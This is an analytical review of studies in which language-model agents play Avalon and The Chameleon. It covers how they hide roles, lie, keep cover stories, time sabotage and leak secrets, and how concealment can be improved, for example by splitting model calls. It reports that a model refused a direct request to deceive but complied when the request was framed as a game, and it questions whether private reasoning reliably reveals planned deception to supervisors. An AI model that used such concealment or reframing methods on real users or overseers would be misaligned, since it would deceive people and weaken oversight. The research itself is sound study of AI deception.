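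The same gap affects plans. In step 2, the player must break its aim into ordered sub-goals based on the game history, but it makes a new plan each time. An evil player that decides to let two missions succeed before sabotaging the third can't record that decision for later turns. In any case, the prompt for playing a mission card instructs evil players to fail the mission by default, "even if it risks revealing your identity", although ReCon also instructs them to talk carefully.

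### Win rates against chain-of-thought players

Wang and colleagues tested ReCon with ChatGPT and Claude 2 in their six-player game. In the first test, ReCon agents played the good side against chain-of-thought agents playing evil. In the second, which tested ReCon as evil, both sides used ReCon. The results given here are for ChatGPT, the only model used in the second test.

| Good side | Evil side | Good won | Evil won |
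|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Chain of thought | 15.0% | 85.0% |
| ReCon | Chain of thought | 83.3% | 16.7% (by subtraction) |
| ReCon | ReCon | 19.4% | 70.6% |

The last row adds up to only 90%, so one of its figures is probably a misprint. The paper doesn't give the number of games behind these percentages, but most are consistent with samples of about 20.

Wang and colleagues compare the first and last rows and conclude that ReCon is more useful for detecting deception than for deceiving, because the good side wins slightly more often when both sides use it. With samples of about 20 games, the rise from 15.0% to 19.4% is a difference of one game. The middle row also points to a different conclusion. When the good side used ReCon, evil won 16.7% of games without it and 70.6% with it. That gain of 54 points is not much smaller than the 68 points that good gained against chain-of-thought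 opponents.

Better concealment may explain only part of Evil's gain. Step 1 also helps the Assassin work out who Merlin is, and the win rates combine wins on missions and wins by naming Merlin.

### Better prompts or a better model?

In the "ChatGPT" experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote ReCon's first thoughts and drafts and the stronger GPT-4 revised them, while the chain-of-thought baseline used only GPT-3.5. To account for this difference, Wang and colleagues also ran the baseline on GPT-4. It won 40.0% of games as the good side, so a better model alone could account for about 25 of the 68 points. The other 43 are good evidence that the prompts themselves helped. With Claude 2, ReCon also gave the good side its highest win rate, and the paper lists no second model for those runs.

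They then removed parts of ReCon to see which mattered. Every part made a visible difference in each of the three settings (ChatGPT as good, Claude as good and ChatGPT as evil). The two perspective steps helped most on the good side, while refinement had more effect on the evil side.

This makes sense because the two sides know different things. A good player doesn't know who is evil, and step 1 makes it work on that question every turn. An evil player already knows, and has only Merlin and Percival left to find. Its own statements are a greater danger to it, so it benefits from checking them again. Many slips, such as a draft that begins "As the Assassin", are also obvious enough to catch by rereading, without imagining how anyone would react.

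However, removing refinement from an evil player also removes GPT-4, so GPT-3.5 writes everything the other players read. The apparent benefit of revising could therefore come partly from having a better model write the final version. The GPT-4 baseline and the Claude runs help to address this objection for the good side, but the paper has neither for the evil side. A test in which GPT-3.5 revised its own drafts would settle the question.

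### GPT-4 as the judge of concealment

The experiment that comes closest to measuring concealment directly didn't include any evil players' statements. Wang and colleagues played 20 full games with ChatGPT. For every prompt that went to a good player, they generated four responses: one with full ReCon, one without refinement, one without formulation and one with plain chain of thought. This gave more than 2,300 responses, or about 29 situations per game with four responses each. GPT-4 then compared the responses in pairs and chose the better one on six qualities:

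- concealment, or how far the player avoids exposing what it should hide
- logic
- contribution to the team's success
- persuasiveness
- useful information
- creativity

GPT-4 preferred ReCon to chain of thought on all six criteria. For concealment, it judged only the final statements of Merlin and Percival, since ordinary servants have nothing to hide. Both roles are on the good side, so the concealment score measures how well a player hides knowledge and provides no evidence about hiding loyalty.

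The perspective steps also made concealment worse in two comparisons. Adding the role guess to a version without refinement improved nearly every other score but lowered concealment. The same happened when Wang and colleagues added the second-order step to a version without formulation. They conclude that each perspective step needs the other half of ReCon to protect secrets. The first result would make sense if a written role guess gives the player more secrets to reveal and nothing then checks the draft. The second is harder to explain, since the second-order step is supposed to check the draft.

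Using GPT-4 as the judge also causes problems. ReCon's lead in persuasiveness was smaller than Wang and colleagues expected, which they attributed to the private thinking step. Players who thought first spoke more concisely and made fewer rousing appeals to unite against the forces of evil. If GPT-4 counted such appeals as persuasive, its judgments differ from those of most people who play the game. GPT-4 had also apparently revised the ReCon statements before comparing them with GPT-3.5's, so its ratings may be biased towards its own style.

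GPT-4's assessment of concealment could be shallow, as one printed judgement shows. Percival's two candidates for Merlin are Player 3 (Morgana) and Player 6 (Merlin). The chain-of-thought Percival supports a team of Player 3 and the Assassin, and even agrees that a team should include an evil player for balance. The ReCon Percival suggests other members. GPT-4 rated the ReCon version "marginally safer" because the chain-of-thought version openly supports particular players. The judgement doesn't address whether praising Player 3 could reveal anything to the evil side about what Percival knows. Wang and colleagues found GPT-4's judgements largely coherent and reasonable, but report no figures for how often people agreed with them.

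The four responses were also alternatives at a single point in a game, so at most one could be played. A statement could therefore win the comparison on concealment even if it would have trapped the player two missions later.

### Statements that pass and votes that don't fit

ReCon's own check has the same limitation. The second-order step receives the whole log, so a capable model could compare the new draft with everything the player has said and done. But the prompt covers only how the other roles might interpret the draft and whether it contains clues to the speaker's role, not whether it contradicts an earlier statement or vote. The prompt also describes the audience by role, such as Merlin or a servant, without the player's guess about who holds each role, so the model isn't asked how a particular player would react, such as Player 4, who has been suspicious since the first mission.

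A game log in Wang and colleagues' appendix shows an evil player helping the good side, although they don't label which method each player used. Player 5 is the Assassin. The leader proposes Players 3 and 6, who are both good. Player 5 argues that the group should rotate its members and include people who haven't yet been on a mission, then votes for the team anyway. The team would have been rejected without Player 5's vote, and the mission succeeds.

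The solved games show that letting the first mission succeed needn't hurt evil. But Player 5 could have voted against the team, which would have matched its own argument and also served evil's wish for a team with an evil member. Each of Player 5's statements sounds harmless by itself, and a check for clues to its role would probably pass them all. Someone would notice the mismatch only by comparing the statement with the vote.

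The good players were just as inconsistent. Player 6 called the same team "apt" but voted against it, despite being on it. One round earlier, Player 3 had called an identical proposal suitable, voted against it, and then proposed it again as leader. When good players also contradict themselves, a mismatch between talk and votes is weak evidence of which side a player is on. Player 5 may have been safe because the servants' behaviour was equally hard to explain.

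### Limits that Wang and colleagues describe

Some of the reported failures are reasoning errors that careful wording would not fix. In one game, Morgana proposed a team that included Merlin. Percival knew that these two players were Merlin and Morgana, but not which was which. Merlin knows that Morgana is evil and would not propose a team with her on it, so the proposer had to be Morgana. The model playing Percival missed this. In another example, Percival wrote that Merlin was Player 1 or Player 6, then later in the same private thought gave the candidates as Players 3 and 6.

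The models also spoke far more formally than people do in the game. When Wang and colleagues prompted ReCon's players to speak like humans, the good side's win rate fell from 83.3% to 77.8%, and when they also made the private thoughts more human-like, it fell to 70.0%. These drops may amount to only one to three games. A formal style does no harm among other models because they all sound alike, but people would soon notice it.

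Wang and colleagues present the private thoughts as a safety feature because a human supervisor can read them and detect a planned deception. In one example, the Assassin writes that it should blend in by neither fully agreeing nor fully disagreeing, then makes a bland comment about not rushing to conclusions. Wang and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell whether such thoughts are genuine, but consider them reliable because they consistently fit the player's interests. That consistency is weak evidence, because the prompt tells the model its role and goal. The model would probably write thoughts that fit them whether or not those thoughts determined what it said next.

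Developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate as helpful and harmless. GPT-4 refused when Wang and colleagues directly asked it to write something deceptive, but it complied when they put the same deceptive logic into a game of Avalon. They conclude that the training may teach a model to avoid certain content without teaching it to avoid the logic behind that content, and warn that malicious users could exploit this by changing the scenario. They suggest that the model may be imitating evil players whose games appeared in its training text.

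Everyone who plays Avalon has agreed to be lied to, so a model that lies in the game but refuses to lie elsewhere may be drawing a sensible distinction. Malicious users might still disguise a real deception as a game, but Wang and colleagues' example doesn't test that. The example does suggest that refusal isn't what stops models from playing evil roles well.

### Does ReCon still help newer models?

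The original experiments used models from 2023. The best later evidence comes from the 2025 games in which Rahimirad and colleagues ran ReCon on GPT-4.1. Those games had no Merlin, so evil could win only on missions. The totals below sum the results against the four good and three evil teams that didn't play at random.

| Agent | Won as evil (80 games) | Won as good (60 games) |
|---|---|---|
| ReCon on GPT-4.1 | 60 | 18 |
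| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 39 |
| o4-mini | 29 | 16 |
| GRAIL on GPT-4.1 | doesn't play evil | 41 |

ReCon was by far the strongest evil player and one of the weaker good ones, the reverse of what one would expect from Wang and colleagues' ethics statement. Part of the reason may be its role guess, which the model writes out and revises every turn. This seems to be a poor substitute for tracking which pairs of players could be evil. GRAIL, which uses the same language model but calculates its beliefs outside the model, won more than twice as many games as ReCon without a second-order step.

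The role guess matters less for evil players, because they don't need to find each other. ReCon's prompts may have helped them by giving them a private plan and a chance to revise. But Rahimirad and colleagues didn't test GPT-4.1 as an evil player without ReCon, so the advantage could come from the model. They also didn't run ReCon's prompts on DeepSeek-R1 or o4-mini, so it's unclear whether a model that already reasons at length gains anything from them.

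Although ReCon had success as evil, it did not stay hidden from GRAIL. By the end of games against ReCon and the reasoning models, GRAIL correctly and confidently identified the evil players. It could also tell the sides apart when novice humans played evil, but with much less confidence. Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that people are better at deception than these agents, but caution that the good and evil agents had different prompts. They expect that an agent would need second-order reasoning to play Merlin or deceive others, and they leave this to future work.

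The 500 games that Zhang, Ye and colleagues ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, described earlier, allow a more direct comparison because every agent used the same main model. ReCon did about three points better than the simpler ReAct agent on each side. If the random draw gave the six agents similar numbers of seats, both differences are smaller than one standard error. Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason before it answers, so ReCon's extra prompts may add less. The trained Refiner helped evil players far more than ReCon did. Like ReCon's second-order step, it anticipates how others will respond, but it learned to do this from rewards instead of following a prompt.

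More recent projects have moved away from asking players to imagine each other's thoughts. Ellawela varies how deeply the model itself reasons, which mostly affects when players sabotage. Wu and colleagues focus on memory, observing that untrained models often fail to keep consistent beliefs and act on earlier evidence. Their agent therefore converts the raw history into a structured description of the game. This could preserve more than ReCon's role guess, especially if the description included a player's claims as well as its beliefs. The agent's gains in Avalon were too small to show whether it helps a hidden player keep its claims consistent.

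## Where models lose track of their cover story

In the published transcripts, models playing hidden roles give themselves away in several ways, often so early in a game that they have little to remember. A better memory would therefore prevent only some of their mistakes. Sorting the mistakes by cause helps separate those that should get worse as the public record grows from those that would also appear in a short game.

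### Announcing a side and planning aloud

Light and colleagues print one AvalonBench discussion as an example of bad play. Player 0, who is the Assassin and the leader, proposes a mission with Player 1, praises Player 1's dedication "to the cause of Evil" and promises that the two will make the mission fail. Player 1, a Servant, refuses to support the team. In another example, the Assassin tells the whole table that Player 0 is Merlin and adds that it is confident in its own ability to deceive.

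The benchmark's instruction not to "pretend to be other roles" may explain some of these confessions, but it explains less when players reveal themselves while trying to hide. In a third discussion, the Minion calls the leader's choice reasonable but adds that it will need to make the mission fail. Two turns later, the Assassin says that it "must be careful not to reveal my true identity as the Assassin". This would make sense as a private note, but AvalonBench gives players nowhere to write one before they speak. The leader in the same round introduces itself as Merlin and then says it must be cautious of Player 2, the Minion. All three players with a secret had revealed it before the leader settled on a team.

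A player can also reveal its side without naming it, by arguing from that side's point of view. In the discussion that Light and colleagues present as a good example, the Minion praises the proposed team as "a good choice for Evil" because it will make the Assassin harder to identify, a reason no player on the Good side would give.

These failures don't depend on the length of the game, and a private thinking step should prevent most of them. Wang and colleagues print a game log in which neither evil player makes such a mistake during the first mission, although the players discuss three proposals at length.

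### Knowing too much

A player can give itself away by mentioning its side or by saying something that only a player in its role could know. In Wang and colleagues' example, Merlin made both mistakes while objecting to a team, even though the prompt warned against disclosure. With ReCon, he expressed reservations about the same team without saying how he knew.

AvalonBench's example of a good discussion contains a subtler case. The leader, who is the Assassin, proposes a team of Players 0, 1 and 4 (itself), arguing that it includes both Merlin and a loyal servant. Light and colleagues describe this as a skilful attempt to argue from the good side's perspective. The argument is risky, because a servant couldn't know that a team includes Merlin, and Merlin would have good reason not to say so.

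Two newer studies suggest that models find it hard to hold back what they know even in very short tasks. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 scenes in which a model speaks for a character who can't perceive something that the prompt contains. In one, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang measures the leak as follows:

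net use = share of replies that name the scene's own fact − share that name the twin's fact

Lucky guesses cancel out, so a score of 0 means the hidden fact had no effect on the replies, and a score of 100 percentage points means every reply revealed it.

Eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, averaged 67 points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72 for speech it couldn't hear. When Zhang asked separately whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes, but in the scenes they got right they still scored 68 points. Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered the scores by about 20 points, from more than 80. Letting the models reason first made little difference for most of them.

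The leading proprietary models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 scored at most 1 point in the main tests, Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 36, although more reasoning effort reduced one of its scores from 26 to 3. But some of this success depended on the prompt format. When Zhang changed the system prompt, character description, layout and question together, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. A model that leaks no secrets in one Avalon arena may therefore leak them in another with differently worded prompts.

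An evil Avalon player faces a similar task. In the earlier example, D has to talk like a servant who doesn't know that A is good, even though D's prompt says that A is good. Zhang's most reliable remedy is to remove the hidden fact from the prompt, which reduced the leak to zero, but D needs that fact to decide whom to frame. An agent could use one model call with the secret knowledge to choose a target, and a second call, given only the public record, to word the accusation. Its prompt would contain no basis for writing that A is definitely good. ReCon, by contrast, supplies the player's private role information at every step, including the final revision.

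Zhang's characters only have to leave something out. Merlin has the harder job of hinting at a secret without giving it away. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) tested language models on a similar task in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, using the party game The Chameleon. In their four-player version, three players know which of 16 words is the secret one, and the chameleon doesn't. Each player says one word, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. A chameleon who is caught can still win by guessing the secret word, so the other three have to show each other that they know the word without revealing it to the chameleon.

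With GPT-5 in every seat, the three informed players caught the chameleon in 64 of 100 games. The chameleon then guessed the secret word every time, so the informed players won no games. They could have won 23% of games (1/4 × 15/16) by saying nothing informative and always voting for the same seat. That strategy catches the chameleon one time in four and leaves it to guess among 16 words. In games played by GPT-4.1, the chameleon could guess the secret about 85% of the time from the first informed player's word alone.

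Telling the models to be cryptic helped little. The table shows how often a caught chameleon guessed the word and how often the informed players won when the same model filled all four seats.

| Informed players | Llama 3.1 70B: chameleon guessed the word | Llama 3.1 70B: informed players won | Qwen3 32B: chameleon guessed the word | Qwen3 32B: informed players won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 86% | 6% | 71% | 11% |
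| Told to be cryptic | 68% | 7% | 68% | 13% |
| Steered | 48% | 11% | 56% | 18% |

In the last row, Karabag and colleagues changed the model's internal activations. They measured how these differed when the model was told to reveal little and when it was told to reveal much, then added a multiple of that difference while the model chose its word. This worked better than any instruction, but the informed players still won less often than they would have by saying nothing useful. Karabag and colleagues suggest that models misjudge how much others can infer from a hint. That would also explain why GPT-3.5's Merlin was so easy to find in AvalonBench.

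Players in The Chameleon say at most one word each, so a long record can't be the cause of the failure. The informed players hide knowledge from an outsider but have no hidden loyalty, so the results are more relevant to Merlin than to the evil players.

### Forgetting who is who

The Assassin who praised Player 1's dedication to evil also had the wrong partner. Player 1 was a Servant, and the Assassin's real partner was Player 2. AvalonBench lists the evil players by number in the Assassin's prompt every time, so the model had been given the correct information.

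A Merlin in the same benchmark made a similar error in its running summary. It wrote that Players 0, 2 and 3 (itself) were good and that Player 4 was the Minion, then added that it still had to work out Player 1's role. Merlin's prompt names both evil players. Even without that information, Player 1 had to be evil, because a five-player game has only three good players and the summary had already listed them. Merlin's next prompt would include both this summary and the names of the evil players.

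Models also lose track of which player they are. Light and colleagues print three further discussions in their appendix, and in all of them the model playing Player 0 writes as Player 1. In one, Player 3 is the leader and has just announced that it is Merlin. On its next turn, it writes as Player 4 and hesitates to trust the leader because the group can't be sure of the leader's "true identity as Merlin". Player 4 then agrees with Player 3's hesitation. The model playing Player 3 had most likely lost its place, though a human Merlin might do this deliberately to confuse the Assassin. The confusion may come partly from numbering the players from 0.

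More memory would not fix any of these mistakes, because the prompts already contained what the players needed. A program could prevent the seat errors by attaching the speaker's number itself and telling the model not to write one.

### Saying one thing and voting another

In Wang and colleagues' game log, the Assassin contradicted itself twice over a team of Players 3 and 6. When one leader proposed the team, the Assassin said it agreed but would like to hear more reasons, and then voted against it. When the same team came up under the next leader, the Assassin argued for rotating the members and then voted for it.

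The players voted on three proposals before the first mission went ahead. The log contains 15 votes by players who had just commented on the team, and on my reading four of those votes contradict the player's comment. The Assassin cast two of the four, and Players 3 and 6 cast the others. Other readers might count differently, because many of the comments are hedged. The sample is far too small to show that evil players contradict themselves more often than other players.

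The prompts make such mismatches likely because the model speaks and votes in separate calls. In the voting prompt, Wang and colleagues remind evil players to aim for a team with one evil member and ask them to consider everyone's past behaviour, but never ask them to check whether the vote fits what they have just said. The Assassin's vote against Players 3 and 6, who are both good, follows these instructions.

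An example from AvalonBench shows how a contradiction can be attributed to the wrong player. The Minion reveals its role while proposing a team. Player 0, a Servant who is writing as Player 1 by mistake, endorses the proposal. The real Player 1 then calls the Minion's claim suspicious. When Player 0 explains its vote against the team, it recalls that Player 1 first agreed with the proposal and then became suspicious of it. Player 0 has mistakenly attributed its own change of mind to Player 1, who was consistent throughout. A program that searched this record for contradictions would flag Player 1 instead of Player 0.

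The Assassin's vote in that round was consistent with what it had said. It said that supporting the team might be worth the risk to gain the others' trust, and then it voted for the team. All three good players voted against, so the only other vote in favor came from a player who had declared itself a Minion.

### Repeating another player's false claim

The servant in Wang and colleagues' paper seems to have been deceived when it accepted the Assassin's argument that a team needs an evil player for balance. AvalonBench also contains a Servant who, as leader, chooses a team so that "both Good and Evil players are represented". This Servant says it reconsidered after hearing the others' concerns, but the printed example doesn't show what they said. An evil player may have suggested the idea there too, or models of that generation might have favored balance in any setting and made the mistake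 unaided.

In a clearer case, the leader claimed that a team of Players 0, 1 and 4 included Merlin. The real Merlin was Player 3, who wasn't on the team and so knew the claim was false. Yet Player 3 said the proposal "seems reasonable" because it included both Merlin and a loyal servant. Light and colleagues interpret "seems" as a subtle warning to the good players. I think it's more likely that Player 3 copied the leader's reason, as the Minion had done one turn earlier.

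Agreeing with others may be a safe habit for a hidden player, but each claim it repeats becomes part of its cover story. If this Merlin later opposed Player 4, it would have to explain why it had supported a team that included Player 4.

### How often players choose a sensible aim and follow it

Transcripts show what can go wrong but not how often. The best count comes from *INTERINTENT* (Liu, Anand and colleagues, 2024), which extends ReCon's prompts. Each turn, before it speaks, the model must pick two or three intentions from a fixed list, such as "Cast suspicion on innocent players" or "Express confusion for failure of mission". It then goes through ReCon's usual steps and may change its intentions before it revises its statement.

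GPT-3.5 played 40 five-player games this way and GPT-4 played five. The GPT-3.5 games alone produced 6,316 intentions, too many to check by hand, so Liu and colleagues focused on 16 types of intention that seemed to affect whether a side won the round. Five master's students in computer science then judged 2,440 choices by GPT-3.5 and 350 by GPT-4.

The students marked a choice as unreasonable if it conflicted with the facts, the player's role or another of the player's intentions. For example, a player might want to defend itself when nobody has accused it, or an evil player might forget its side or its partner and start helping the good side. Evil players sometimes oppose a partner on purpose, so the students also read the player's reasoning and marked such a choice as unreasonable only if the player seemed confused.

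They used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate how well the player carried out its intentions. A 1 means the text ignores the intention, a 3 means it gets the context wrong, and a 5 means it follows the intention clearly and correctly.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 40 | 5 |
| Chosen intentions that were reasonable | 87.5% | 88.8% |
| Responses rated as carrying them out well | 47.5% | 64.8% |
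| Evil won | 82% | 60% |
| Assassin named Merlin, when it had the chance | 41.7% | 33.3% |

Even at an accuracy of almost 90%, errors add up over a game. If errors were independent, a player that chose two intentions per turn with GPT-3.5's accuracy would make at least one unreasonable choice in 23% of its turns, and the chance of at least one over four turns would be about two in three. The other players don't see these choices, though, so an unreasonable intention doesn't necessarily expose anyone.

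Liu and colleagues attribute most unreasonable choices to models forgetting information during long conversations or believing things that other players had made up. They don't say how many errors each cause explains. They may also have missed some memory errors, because players saw only a summary of past rounds, and the students judging their choices had instructions to rely on that summary even where it was wrong. The students could therefore mark a choice as reasonable when it was based on a false summary.

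The low scores for carrying out intentions are harder to interpret as failures of concealment, because the scale gives higher scores to specific statements. A player who wants to cast doubt on someone but says only that it is worried about the team gets a middling score, though such vagueness may be wise for an evil player. The students also agreed only moderately on these ratings, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49 for statements, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

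The data give little indication of whether evil players lose track more often than good ones. Liu and colleagues report that the good side did better at choosing and following intentions, even in games it lost. But their measure divides each side's acceptable results by its number of players, so it depends on how many of the 16 selected intentions the players used as well as how well they used them. A separate accuracy figure for each side would have answered the question. Whatever its accuracy, GPT-3.5's evil side won 82% of its games, so its mistakes rarely led to a loss.

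### What each agent carries into the next round

If forgetting causes many of the errors, the design of an agent's memory should matter. Lan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation*, built one of the more elaborate memories for a six-player game. Each agent has its own store, which marks every entry as public or private. At the start of a new round, the model condenses the old memory and keeps the current discussion in full:

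memory in round *t* = summary of (memory in round *t* − 1) + everything said in round *t*

An exact statement from the first round has therefore passed through three summaries by the fourth, and any of them may drop or distort it. Unlike ReCon, however, the agent also passes on its last plan:

plan in round *t* = Plan(memory, analysis of the other players, plan from round *t* − 1, role, goal, initial strategy)

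Morgana's permanent instructions include her initial strategy, which is to always pretend to be a loyal servant. She therefore can't easily forget which role she is claiming, though she may forget what she has said in that role.

The table compares this design with others. Lan and colleagues also survey earlier agents, and the table's entry on the agent from the 2023 AvalonPlay benchmark draws on their survey.

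| Agent | Earlier discussion | Individual votes | Guesses about roles | Plans and private thoughts | Failure this invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AvalonBench (Light and colleagues) | rewritten summary | left out of the base version | only if the summary keeps them | only if the summary keeps them | contradicting an earlier vote or a claim that the summary dropped |
| ReCon (Wang and colleagues) | full log | in the log | latest guess | dropped | forgetting the reason for a lie or a vote |
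| InterIntent (Liu and colleagues) | summary | only if the summary keeps them | latest guess | earlier intentions not carried forward separately | pursuing an aim that clashes with an earlier one |
| Lan and colleagues | summary, with the current round in full | only if the host announces them and the summary keeps them | worked out again each round | latest plan | contradicting the exact words of an old claim |
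| AvalonPlay | has a memory | secret in the version without discussion | has an analysis step | no planning step | abandoning a strategy that spans several missions |
| Ellawela | transcripts | full record | none listed | none listed | having to infer its own motives from its public acts |

The last column is an inference from the designs, because none of these projects compared memories by counting such failures. Lan and colleagues came closest to testing this when they removed parts of their agent one at a time. The full agent won all ten of its games as the evil side against opponents adapted from a Werewolf agent. It also won all ten without the planning step, so the opponents were too weak to test whether remembering a plan helps a hidden player. The researchers also looked for disguised identities only in the first round of each game, which is too early to tell whether a disguise lasted.

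These designs tend to leave out the model's own claims. In AvalonBench, a summary that an Assassin wrote for itself records that Players 0, 2 and 3 have claimed to be good, that its own role is Assassin and that Player 4 is its partner. It doesn't mention anything the Assassin has claimed, so the model will start the next round without a record of its own cover story.

None of the first four agents in the table keeps a separate list of its own claims, votes and stated reasons, though such a list would be short and easy to maintain. Keeping private thoughts might help too. Liu and colleagues showed models their own thoughts and statements from a round and asked them to identify the intentions behind them. GPT-4 scored an F1 of 84, about the same as people, and GPT-3.5 scored 69. When GPT-4 had to guess other players' intentions from their statements alone, it scored 46 or 47, while people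 scored 61 to 65. So a model that can reread its own reasoning can probably recover why it said something, but Liu and colleagues tested this only within a single round.

### Do contradictions increase as the game goes on?

Liu and colleagues observe that models' output often becomes less clear as a game progresses, which is one reason they ran some of their tests outside the games. But they don't break down unreasonable or badly executed intentions by round. Their only figures by round measure how well readers guess other players' intentions. More history generally helped readers with GPT-3.5's games, but scores rose and fell with GPT-4's wordier games, where GPT-3.5 in particular guessed worse as the history grew.

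Zhang more recently measured how four open-weight models, including Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-9B, use a hidden fact as a conversation goes on. The models did not become more discreet over these short scenes. After four neutral exchanges, net use of the hidden fact was still between 51 and 71 points, and for speech that the character couldn't understand, it had risen by about 16 points since the start. The scenes are much shorter than a game of Avalon, though, and leaking a fact is different from contradicting a cover story.

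Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhang counts, round by round, how often players contradict their own earlier statements or votes. A raw count would also be misleading, because a player has far more earlier statements and votes to contradict in the fifth mission than in the first. It could contradict itself more often even if its error rate per claim did not rise.

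## Choosing when to sabotage, within a game and across games

Timing sabotage well requires a plan, whereas a player can contradict itself in one careless sentence. An evil player who lets early missions succeed to earn a place on a later one must keep count, because evil can let at most two missions succeed.

### What a fail costs and what a success buys

How much suspicion a fail card brings on the player who plays it depends on the size of the team. Suppose D is evil and plays the only fail card on a mission in a five-player game. Before the mission, each ordinary servant gives D a 50% chance of being evil. The table shows that chance after the mission, if the servant relies on deduction alone and treats every possible evil pair as equally likely.

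| Size of the team | Servant on the team with D | Servant who stayed behind |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 100% | 60% |
| Three | 60% | 50% |

When a mission with a team of three fails, a servant who was not on the team learns nothing, because every possible pair of evil players includes at least one team member. A fail on a team of two reveals much more. This is consistent with the proof by Carminati and colleagues that, under perfect play, evil loses nothing by letting both two-person missions succeed.

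A success proves nothing about D, so it builds trust only if the others expect evil players to sabotage. Suppose A and D go on a two-person mission that succeeds, and A thinks that an evil player would let such a mission pass with probability *q*. Then A's new estimate is:

chance that D is evil = *q* / (1 + *q*)

Waiting gains an evil player the most trust when other players don't expect it. If A believes that evil players always sabotage, *q* is 0 and A trusts D completely. If *q* is 36%, A's estimate of the chance that D is evil falls from 50% to 26%. If *q* is 75%, it falls only to 43%. If A believes that evil players always wait, the estimate stays at 50%, so D has given the good team a success and gained no trust.

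Saad and colleagues assigned numbers to this trade in the program that built their artificial games. It adds 1.0 to the suspicion score of everyone on a failed mission and subtracts 0.3 from the score of everyone on a successful one, so a player needs more than three successes to make up for one failure. These values are the designers' assumptions and don't vary with team size. The program also sets which missions fail before it picks the teams, so its evil players never choose when to sabotage.

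### Do models wait longer if they think longer?

In 2023, Light and colleagues pointed out an evil leader in one of GPT-3.5's discussions who seemed to follow the "sleeper agent" strategy. Ellawela has since counted how often models delay sabotage, across 188 games with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in every seat.

| Dataset | Games | Players | Memory of earlier games | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
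| A | 50 | 5 | yes | low |
| B | 60 | 5 to 10 | yes | low |
| C | 60 | 5 to 10 | no | low |
| D | 18 | 5 | yes | low, medium or high (six games each) |

The role description tells evil players to sabotage missions but lets them decide when. On each mission, they choose success or fail "strategically" and give a reason. Wang and colleagues' prompt, by contrast, tells evil players to fail missions by default.

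| Reasoning effort | Average thinking time per decision | Games | Games in which evil let an early mission pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (dataset D) | 7.5 seconds | 6 | 0 |
| Medium | 37.5 seconds | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| High | 107 seconds | 6 | 4 (67%) |
| Low (other five-player games) | not given separately | 76 | 27 (36%) |

Ellawela combines the medium and high levels, which gives 9 of 12 games (75%), and concludes that more reasoning allows more sophisticated deception.

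The contrast with 0 out of 6 is probably exaggerated. If evil players at low effort let an early mission pass in 36% of games, there would still be about a 7% chance of six games in a row in which they never did. The larger baseline, 27 out of 76, is safer. If every game were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 9 out of 12 and 27 out of 76 about once in 80 times. But the players in dataset D remembered earlier games, so a habit that worked in one game could have carried over to the next, and the 12 games therefore provide less evidence than 12 separate trials would.

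The total of 76 games is also hard to explain. Datasets A, B and C contain only 70 five-player games, so the total may include the six low-effort games from dataset D. If so, the rate in the other games is 27 out of 70, or 39%, which hardly changes the comparison.

Evil players didn't wait to sabotage steadily more often as effort increased, either. At high effort the model thought almost three times as long as at medium effort, but evil players waited in one fewer game. At most, the data suggest that a model with very little time to think tends to sabotage sooner.

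Counting games instead of decisions makes the rates harder to interpret. The paper doesn't define which missions count as early. Evil players can let a mission pass only if they are on it, and three of the ten possible teams of two have no evil player. A better measure would be the share of evil players' cards on each mission that were success cards.

Ellawela's main example comes from a medium-effort game in which Eve let missions 1 and 3, the two-person missions, pass before sabotaging a later one. If both succeeded, mission 2 must have failed, since a third success would have ended the missions before Eve sabotaged anything. Eve's partner probably sabotaged it. Together they would have let the small missions succeed and failed a large one, much as the theory allows. But evil players can't talk privately during the missions, so they may not have planned this, and a single game is weak evidence.

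An evil player can let a mission pass without having a long-term plan. On a team of two, it may play success just because it realises that a fail would expose it, with no idea of what to do later. Since the model gives a reason with every card, someone could check how often it mentions a later mission.

It is also unclear whether waiting helped evil win. When good completed three missions, the Assassin correctly named Merlin 67% of the time at low effort, 75% at medium and 100% at high. Each figure comes from only three or four attempts, so good must have completed three missions in three of the six games at low effort, four at medium and three or four at high. Evil players who waited therefore won no more games on missions than those who sabotaged early. With six games per level, this is only weak evidence against waiting.

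### Reputations that last from game to game

Ellawela lets models remember how others behaved in earlier games, as people who play Avalon regularly do. After each game, the program reveals every role, and each player writes a short assessment of its own play and an observation about each of the others. In the next game, each player's prompt contains its last three self-assessments and all the observations it has collected. Lan and colleagues also had agents learn from past games, but told them to write advice about roles and leave out players' names. Such advice can help an agent play the Assassin better, but not decide whether to trust a particular player.

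In dataset A, players called Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve played 50 games in a row. Ellawela found 105 references to past behaviour in their discussions, about two per game. In the third game, for example, Bob preferred to send Alice and Diana because both tended to play straightforwardly early on. The search included words such as "usually", which can also refer to the current game, so the true number may be lower.

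The players' observations about one another depended heavily on role. The table shows how often they used two of the words that Ellawela counted.

| Player | "Straightforward" when good | "Straightforward" when evil | "Subtle" when good | "Subtle" when evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 27 | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| Eve | 16 | 1 | 9 | 16 |
| Alice | 28 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

A player is good in three games out of five on average, so a word unrelated to role would appear one and a half times as often for good roles. "Straightforward" appears 71 times for good roles and 2 times for evil ones. The pattern for "subtle" is weaker and doesn't hold for Alice. The table leaves out Charlie and Diana, whom the others called subtle most often.

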